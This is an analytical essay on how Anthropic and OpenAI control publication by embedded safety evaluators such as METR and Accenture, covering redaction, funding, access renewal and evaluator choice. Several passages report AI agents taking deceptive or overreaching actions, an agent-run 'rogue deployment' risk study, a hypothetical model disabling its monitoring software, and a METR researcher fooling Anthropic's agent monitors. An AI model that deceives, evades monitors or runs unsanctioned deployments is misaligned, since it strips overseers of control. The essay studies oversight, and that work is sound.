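In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every leading AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge at length.

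Amodei also said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Outside experts wanted more detail. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding evaluators in OpenAI and Anthropic.

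Both promises left room for redaction. Amodei's covered key findings, but not necessarily the evidence for them. According to Radar Digital, OpenAI's document of 22 September combined editorial autonomy with protection of confidential information and intellectual property.

On 13 October, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two anonymous sources familiar with the talks. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to these sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, almost two weeks after OpenAI's document. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

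Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

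These replies don't refute the anonymous sources, though the sources may have an interest in the outcome of the negotiation. Anthropic's reply confirms part of their story, since a right to sign off on a report is an approval right. OpenAI describes a right to redact, which is less than it required of METR a year earlier. OpenAI doesn't say in its reply who decides whether a cut is large.

Reuters also saw at least one contract, but accounts of it contradict each other. Stan writes that it allows evaluators to publish confidential details without the company's consent. According to Radar Digital, the documents show that some contracts forbid this. Radar Digital's version seems more likely, because confidentiality agreements ordinarily forbid such publication and a company that had already given up its right to consent would have had little left to negotiate. If that version is correct, the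 companies' power depends on how each contract defines confidential information, as it does in university research agreements.

### The risk of leaks

The companies justify their demands mainly by the risk of leaks. According to Reuters, they worry that evaluators who work inside one company could take its secrets to a rival. These secrets are valuable because both companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings.

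The worry that evaluators could pass training methods to competitors is reasonable, but control over publication would do little to prevent it, because an evaluator who wanted to do this would be unlikely to put the method in a report first. Two measures under discussion fit the problem better: company employees could observe the embedded teams at work, and the companies could stop evaluators embedded at one of them from working at another at the same time.

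Both measures have drawbacks. Staff may speak less openly to an evaluator while a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two companies would be difficult for an organisation as small as METR, which relies on some of its people to compare one company's practices with another's. The ban would cause fewer problems if it applied only to individuals, so that the organisation could send a different team to each company.

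Evaluators can also reduce the risk themselves. In February, METR (2026) described its system for sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

METR has had security problems of its own. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. AI companies could fairly make better security a condition of access, but a right to approve METR's reports would not have prevented either attack.

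Companies have a stronger case for control when the report would reveal a secret. But one of Reuters' sources pointed out that what a company considers crucial intellectual property may overlap with what people need to judge a model's risk. METR ran into this overlap when it studied whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the staff's use of AI. A competitor would want much of this data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

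Some information is both commercially sensitive and needed by readers to judge the results, so no wording can fully satisfy both the company and the evaluator. Disclosing a company's computing power, for example, gives its rivals useful information, but withholding the figure means readers have to trust the evaluator's reading of it. The two sides can still agree on who settles disputes and what the evaluator may tell readers about the decisions.

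### Anthropic's terms for METR

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes, however, that the news raised questions about how independent such a close arrangement could be.

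Anthropic wants to keep some information from the public because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, as with information about computing power and training. It therefore wants to show such information to evaluators and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

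Anthropic has no veto, so METR can publish a report that Anthropic dislikes, but Anthropic can still remove material from it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, describes the terms of one assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's staff had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, so these terms may predate the October announcement.

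A right to redact "any non-public information" is much broader than the two reasons Anthropic gave in October. It could cover an embarrassing fact that would help neither an attacker nor a competitor, such as staff skipping a planned safety test. An evaluator is better protected if the two sides agree on narrow categories of redaction before the work begins, because the company then has to choose them without knowing the results. METR's main protection in the November review was its right to tell readers about the redactions. If an evaluator can also criticise the redactions, as METR did with Anthropic's report in 2025, the company has a reason to redact less.

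METR published an unwelcome finding under these terms. It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 22 October, METR also published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. So neither company was blocking every unfavourable finding. It is much less clear how either would treat a finding that could stop a major launch.

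Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection. She argues that readers shouldn't have to rely on an evaluator's conclusions at all, because the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. An accountant's opinion is useful to people who never see a company's books because accountants follow shared rules. AI evaluators have no comparable rules, and other researchers will find it harder to develop them if they can't see the evidence. Cotra's argument doesn't require companies to publish instructions for an attack, but it weakens the case for redacting information because it is commercially sensitive.

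Gyges denies that METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but the comparison is weak on this point because a bank can't send its supervisor away. The right to publish is still worth something, though, because the public would keep the reports METR has already published even if Anthropic ended METR's access.

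### The sign-off right over new firms

The terms that METR got don't apply to everyone. The four arrangements below differ mainly in whether the company can stop a report.

| Arrangement | Can the company stop a report? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR, 2025 | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval |
| OpenAI's practice, as it described it in October 2026 | No | Confidential details |
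| Anthropic with METR, autumn 2026 | No | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic with new firms, October 2026 | Yes | Anything, by withholding its sign-off |

Stan reports that Anthropic keeps a right to sign off on new firms' reports because those firms are still learning how its models work. A new firm may well misread a test or fail to see that a detail is sensitive. But Anthropic could address errors by commenting on the draft and protect sensitive details by redacting them. The sign-off right matters only when the firm has considered Anthropic's comments and still disagrees, in which case Anthropic can stop the report whether or not the firm is right.

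New firms also have little power to refuse such a term. METR has a reputation and has worked with several companies, while a newcomer may need Anthropic as its first client. Some newcomers may also depend on Anthropic for money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. If the sign-off right also covers Accenture, Anthropic both pays for the evaluation and decides whether the report comes out.

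A trial period would be easier to defend if it ended on a fixed date or after a fixed number of reports. If Anthropic alone decides when a firm has learned enough, the firm has a reason to keep its early reports agreeable.

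## Redaction: what is removed, who decides and what readers are told

A company that has given up its veto but kept a right to redact can't stop a report, but it can still decide which facts readers see. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best-documented case because METR has commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions since October 2025. Some of those redactions hardly mattered, but in November 2026 Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind a finding that a committee of the British Parliament has since asked to check.

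### From draft to published text

The company and the evaluator first make an access agreement, which sets out what the company may remove and what the evaluator may tell readers about the removals. The evaluator then writes a full draft, including confidential material. The company marks the passages it wants removed and gives its reasons, and the two sides negotiate. The evaluator can offer a substitute that reveals less, such as a range in place of an exact figure. If they still disagree, the company makes the final decision about its confidential information, and the evaluator about its own conclusions. Under a good agreement, the evaluator also writes a redaction summary, a short statement of whether the company had or used redaction rights and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material.

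Substitutes for redacted details can work quite well. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's plan to remove the details of how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two of its models. METR's view of the newer model depended on those details, so it recommended that Anthropic summarise them. In the published version, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power needed to match a model's performance with a fixed set of methods. Readers therefore learned what kind of evidence METR had seen, though not the estimate itself.

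Redaction can leave a conclusion unchanged but remove the evidence readers need to check it. Suppose the hypothetical institute from earlier sections also tested the company's previous model, which switched off its monitoring software in 7 of 100 runs, against 14 for the new one. The institute writes that the new model does this about twice as often. The company never released the older model and, to protect that secret, asks the institute to remove both counts. The institute's statement is still accurate, but the finding now looks firmer than it is. With the counts, a reader could have worked out that if the two models were equally prone to the behaviour, a gap this large would still appear by chance more than one time in ten.

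Readers can see a redaction if it is marked, but an edit may leave no trace. On 1 September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then "review and edit the text", and METR signed off on the version that went into Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed this process, but readers can't tell from the disclosure whether Anthropic corrected a typing error or softened a finding.

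The roles are different when METR reviews one of Anthropic's own risk reports. Anthropic writes the report and redacts it, while METR reads the full text and gives a public opinion on the redactions. In the 2025 review, Anthropic asked METR to judge them on four criteria:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
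- whether any of them mattered to a point on which METR and Anthropic disagreed

METR approved of the 2025 redactions, which covered details such as how Anthropic filters its training data. Anthropic had also marked every removal where it occurred. METR could therefore assure readers that the redactions didn't affect the rest of the text.

### The five redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report

In March 2026, METR applied the same criteria to Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through harmful autonomous actions. Anthropic sent METR one version on 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and METR (2026) reviewed each separately. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the revised version, from which Anthropic withheld five passages.

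| Passages | Anthropic's stated reason | METR's view of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Intellectual property protection | Appropriate |
| One | Intellectual property protection | The passage contains no intellectual property but is commercially sensitive |
| One | Public safety | "Public safety and operational security" would be more accurate |

METR assessed the effect of redacting the five passages as a group. It thought that disclosing any of them would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. It added that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside, but it didn't say which passage. The redacted material didn't greatly influence METR's conclusions.

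METR accepted the "intellectual property" label for all four passages, which was generous for the fourth. Readers will take that label to mean something like a training method, whereas "commercially sensitive" covers much more, including facts that are merely unflattering. Readers have only the label to go on, so a loose one misleads them about what was removed.

Anthropic's private answers to METR probably mattered more than the five redactions. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and its report does not include the answers. METR had raised a significant objection to Anthropic's account of whether its training rewarded models for seeking power, but downgraded it to minor after Anthropic described further checks. METR dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research. METR told readers about both changes,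 but they can't see the explanation that persuaded it to drop the second objection. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published these answers.

Some of the private information reached the public through METR's review, including facts unflattering to Anthropic. An automated scan of the training environments had failed on 4 percent of them. Anthropic also admitted to methodological problems in one of its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. The admission slightly reduced METR's worry about that ability, because the model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported, but it also made METR expect more undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

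### The assessment of Anthropic's acceleration

In autumn 2026, METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If each model helps build the next one, progress could become much faster, and people outside the company would have less time to react. Most of the evidence is internal.

METR's access was unusually deep. According to Bot Mutiny, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which includes data on each stage of training, test scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's performance. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access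 to the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or to 3, and Brinsa notes that the team wasn't unanimous. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

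The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts only for error in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

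The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

A speedup of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic is progressing barely faster than before, while 2.9 would mean that it is making almost three years of its earlier progress in one. The public scores are not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth. METR had other evidence to draw on, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its redaction summary that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", although METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk.

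METR also provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said it had described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, either in the table or elsewhere in the text. The comparison below, drawn from outside commentary, gives an idea of which information readers did and did not receive.

| Question | What METR could publish | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
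| How much faster is progress? | The index scores and their uncertainty | A wide range of other evidence of acceleration (Cotra) |
| How much of this is due to AI? | A guess of about 80 percent | METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause (Cotra) |
| Will something slow it down? | The conclusion that METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year (Lorica) | The analysis of various bottlenecks (Mowshowitz) |

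Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports the first two removals. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted report. Brinsa describes the second removal more mildly, writing that outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to compare the explanations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, treats the absence of obvious bottlenecks as an important part of the result, but readers have to accept that finding without seeing the analysis.

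Some of the evidence left after redaction was weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls also concerned people's own productivity, which can rise far more than the company's overall progress, because an experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power.

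Cotra's post shows how outsiders work with the material left to them. She asked how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work if overall progress has doubled. She assumed that progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods, so the search for better methods must have sped up by two to three times. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find, which raised her guess to about ten. She noted that this "lines up surprisingly well" with the staff's answer of 12. She states her assumptions openly, but she had little besides the emoji polls to check her result against.

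### The public and private versions of the August report

On the same day, METR published its review of the material on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that factor. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

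METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers than "less than two".

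The public statement accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess. But nobody can measure this kind of acceleration to within a few hundredths, so Anthropic had little basis for placing itself firmly on one side of the threshold. Readers could easily have concluded that the threshold was still some way off. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), published on 14 August, reported the reassuring part, that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

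It's also hard to see what a competitor could have learned from Anthropic's doubt about whether the figure was above or below two. Anthropic could have cut the private wording from METR's review, but evidently let METR report it in November. Anthropic could probably have published this doubt in August without revealing how it trains its models.

This kind of omission is harder to notice than a blacked-out passage, which shows readers that something is missing and lets them ask about it. A more confidently worded sentence gives them no reason to suspect that another version exists, and they learned of this case only because METR had read both versions.

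### What readers can learn from a redaction summary

Redaction summaries help readers tell a well-supported report from one they largely have to take on trust. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, METR wrote that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted in the text. In its review of the August report, METR said it had described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. For the acceleration assessment, METR reported that most of its best evidence had been removed. A reader who saw only these statements would know to treat the acceleration assessment with more caution.

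The summaries can also deter needless redactions, because journalists and politicians may ask questions when they see a note that a finding rests on missing evidence, as they did in November.

Readers can't tell from a redaction summary, even a completely honest one, whether the evaluator interpreted the missing evidence correctly. This was a problem in the acceleration assessment, where METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. METR's number could be wrong, and another competent team might have settled on 1.5 from the same data.

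Evaluators may be unable even to describe what has been removed. METR found it hard to describe some redactions clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove. The more specific that information is, the more vaguely the evaluator has to describe it, and the harder it is for readers to judge whether it matters.

Evidence can also stay hidden without any redaction. The company may refuse to give the evaluator a document, as Anthropic was free to do, or may leave the evidence out of its own report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found no specific redactions to comment on. Yet Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence, including its internal research tests and a staff survey, whose results it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence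 was appropriate. Judged by its redactions alone, this report would seem more open than the one on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five marked passages.

### Keeping secrets from rivals while letting others check

Anthropic told METR that the redactions in the acceleration assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed in a post with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check, but thought the details could show other companies how to go faster (quoted by Brinsa from the Associated Press).

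The argument has some merit. If METR is right, Anthropic has found ways of using AI that roughly double its rate of progress. Publishing them would help competitors do the same, which would worry anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast to control. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction served safety. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

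On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the complete METR safety report. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, writes that Anthropic's alternative was to explain each redaction.

In a reply dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Anthropic refused to provide the report or the missing information (White, 2026). White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, gave a single reason for all the redactions, which was that the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The Claude Opus 4.6 report had passage-by-passage labels that METR could agree or disagree with, but the letter has none. White conceded that the redactions make it hard for others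 to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Byrne answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that Anthropic might have grounds for not publishing the material, but argued that it could still show the material to a committee in confidence. Byrne's argument is stronger. The harm Anthropic describes would happen only if its competitors saw the evidence, and a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. Anthropic could reply that every new reader makes a leak more likely, but it could reduce that risk by letting a few people read the report at its offices without taking a copy away.

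Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all, and wants the United States Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if need be. The arrangement is reasonable for the public, which knows more about Anthropic's progress than it did before METR's report. Members of Congress who read the full text could find out whether Anthropic had removed anything merely because it was embarrassing. They would be less able to judge whether METR had drawn the right conclusion from ambiguous data on training and staff productivity. A second evaluator with the same evidence and the same duty of confidentiality could check METR's conclusion without Anthropic publishing the evidence.

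## Influence without a clause: renewal, access and goodwill

A funder with no right to veto or redact a paper can still change what researchers publish, because they anticipate its reaction. They may soften a sentence, pick a safer question or leave a result unpublished without being asked. This self-censorship is hard to document because it isn't written into any contract, and researchers may sincerely regard their choices as good editing.

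Suppose the hypothetical institute that found a model switching off its monitoring software in 14 of 100 runs hopes to test the company's next model, and the company has no rights over the text of the report. The director might write that the model tampered with its monitoring "in a minority of runs", which is true. She might hold the report back until the company has agreed to the next project. Next time, she might study whether the company's fix worked instead of looking for new failures. An outsider who read the contract and everything the institute published would find nothing wrong.

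Even without a contract clause, a funder can influence publication by controlling the next grant or the next round of access, or by choosing who does the evaluation. Personal ties can have the same effect without anyone exercising control, since people don't like to embarrass their friends or donors.

### Renewal of money

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who ran the Open Markets programme on monopolies at New America, a Washington think tank, posted a statement praising the fine. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired its board until 2016. Schmidt let New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, know he was displeased, the New York Times reported that August. The statement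 disappeared from the website and came back a few hours later. Within days, Slaughter told Lynn that his team would have to leave.

New America denied that Google had asked for this, and Slaughter said that Lynn had repeatedly broken the organisation's standards of openness and collegiality. Google said it respected the independence of the groups it supports. Even if these replies were true, the money could still have mattered. A year earlier, when Lynn was organising a conference on monopolies, Slaughter had written to him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google, and asked him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others".

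The email shows how a researcher can come under pressure even if the funder pays for none of his own work. His colleagues stood to lose funding, and his own president reminded him of that. The email doesn't establish why Slaughter dismissed the team a year later. Lynn's group lost its place at New America but kept publishing as an independent institute.

Facebook's gift to the Technical University of Munich raised the same worry before anyone had published anything. In January 2019 the company promised $7.5 million over five years for a new institute on the ethics of AI. The university and the institute's director, Christoph Lütge, said Facebook would have no say over topics or results. According to later German press reports on the contract, however, the money came in instalments that Facebook could stop. If so, the institute was formally independent but had to keep its donor content each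 year, as if applying for a renewal. A donor who wants to give up this power can pay the whole sum at the start or commit to it irrevocably.

OpenAI has tried to make independence part of how it selects researchers. In September 2026 it offered $5 million for studies of how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) lists ten criteria for judging proposals. One is that readers could trust a project's results, whether or not those results suit companies that sell AI products. Applicants must also disclose industry funding and other possible conflicts of interest.

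Another of the ten criteria is how well the work complements OpenAI's internal research agenda. A panel of the company's internal experts and advisers picks the winners, and the money comes from the company, not the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI may also prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. That preference could expose the company to more criticism, since such a study can find that ChatGPT harms teenagers. Fit with the internal agenda is more worrying, because a company can give a low score to a proposal to study a harm it has no plans to study itself. Applicants can guess this and may propose something else.

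The timetable lets OpenAI see results early. OpenAI promised to notify the winners by 13 November and requires an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings "where appropriate". Grantees must also submit a final report to OpenAI. OpenAI strongly encourages them to publish but doesn't make publication a condition of the grant. A researcher with an awkward result could therefore meet every obligation by reporting it only to OpenAI.

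OpenAI could fix this fairly easily by requiring every grantee to post the final report. The independence criterion can't fix it, because the panel applies that criterion before there are any findings. The prospect of a second grant influences researchers later, when they know what they have found and are deciding how to write it up.

### Renewal of access: the Frontier Risk Report

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs them to give it access again. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the best evidence on how this need affects an evaluator, because METR described the effects itself.

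METR investigated whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the situation between 16 February and 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how staff used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four.

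The companies had no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information they supplied. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which is fair because OpenAI had approved METR's reports the year before.

The companies did have a *silent exit*, meaning that any of them could leave before publication without the public learning that it had taken part. The option lasted until a company approved the disclosure of non-public information, a step that came after METR had prepared the private reports. A company could thus have read METR's assessment of it, disliked what it read and left. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth took part. (What anyone can infer from such a silence is a separate problem.)

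A silent exit can affect a report even if no company uses it or threatens to. The evaluator knows that if it pushes a company too hard, it could lose access to that company's models and data, which could leave a report on the whole industry incomplete. METR acknowledged that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies" and gave this as its reason for offering the exit.

The same concern affected smaller decisions. METR set itself "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, so it accepted some that it might otherwise have contested. It noted a redaction in the text only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. According to the redaction summary, nothing else important to the conclusions was missing,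 but that could be true even if a fair amount of other material had been removed.

METR also left out some unflattering claims because, it said, they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Cutting weak, marginal claims may have improved the report, but METR didn't say whether it held flattering claims to the same standard. Uneven cuts can skew a report even when each one is defensible. If a draft contains five weak, marginal claims that flatter the companies and five that don't, deleting only four of the unflattering ones makes the report more favorable to the companies than the evidence warrants.

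The decision to avoid "salient comparisons between companies" probably deprived readers of more. METR had examined four competitors from the inside within a month, and almost nobody else could say which of them monitored its agents most closely. A ranking would have helped customers and regulators but embarrassed whichever company came last. That company would have had a good reason to refuse to take part again, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. There's also an innocent reason for caution, since the companies may have answered METR's questions in different levels of detail and a ranking could have punished the most candid one.

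METR stood by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations". It also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

The published findings support this defence to some extent, because no company would have chosen to advertise them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust, and that the danger would grow substantially within months. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for its supporters, agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions". The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

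The most specific weakness METR reported, however, was at Anthropic, the company that had given it the most access. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An Anthropic employee had initiated this test separately from the wider assessment, and METR had no similar test to report for the other three companies. If openness leads to more detailed criticism, companies have a reason to be less open, and an evaluator that wants to reward openness has a reason to soften its criticism.

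In its summary for supporters, METR claims that no earlier independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks was as rigorous as the Frontier Risk Report. The summary leaves out the silent exit, the high bar for contesting redactions and the unflattering claims. METR depends on its donors too, and it gave them a more flattering account of its independence than it gave the public. Nobody was deceived, since updates to donors are usually promotional and this one links to the full report.

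An evaluator that made the same compromises as METR but kept quiet about them would have looked more independent, despite being less honest. Critics who use METR's admissions against it should take this into account, because penalizing them discourages other evaluators from making similar admissions.

### Choosing the evaluator

A company that picks its own evaluator has some influence before the work starts. It can choose a firm it already does business with, or one with a reputation for being easy to work with. Other firms that want the job notice which ones the company picks.

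On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, the company named as a partner Accenture, a consulting firm with annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture had agreed only that January to buy Faculty, which then had about 400 staff, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

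Anthropic acknowledged the drawback of paying for its own evaluation. Stanciuc reports that in the same announcement, the company said it would prefer pooled or government funding but that such funding did not yet exist. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. It also states that Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models.

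Accenture and Anthropic were already close. In December 2025 they had announced a joint business group with a practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organisations published the open letter that Hinton had signed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out their demands, including that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they examine. Accenture fails that condition. The signatories aren't disinterested, since several run or work for organisations that could compete with Accenture for evaluation work, but the condition is an old one in financial auditing.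 Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law has barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

How much Accenture depends on Anthropic is debatable. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Accenture's revenue, and a firm of that size could survive losing the client, while an institute with 20 staff might not. But if most of the money went to Faculty, it would amount to around $500,000 a year for each of the 400 people who joined Accenture from there and who will write the findings.

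The fee may matter less than Accenture's other business. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt Claude, so a report that Claude is unsafe could hurt its own sales as well as Anthropic's. Pooled funding would not remove this conflict. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture has tens of thousands of people trained on Claude, so it seems hard for it to meet that standard, at least on the operational side.

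Accenture isn't Anthropic's only evaluator. Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Multiple evaluators help if they examine the same questions, because Accenture would then risk embarrassment if it missed something that METR reported. If Anthropic gives each evaluator a separate subject, nobody will check Accenture's work.

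Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that the two companies also plan to work with other evaluators and AI developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but could also give it a reason to please all of them, since developers deciding whether to hire it would look at how it had treated others.

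With a pooled fund, Anthropic would no longer control payments to its evaluators, but it might still choose them. Anthropic chose METR, for example, which takes no money from the company. To remove the influence that comes from choosing evaluators, someone other than the company would have to assign them.

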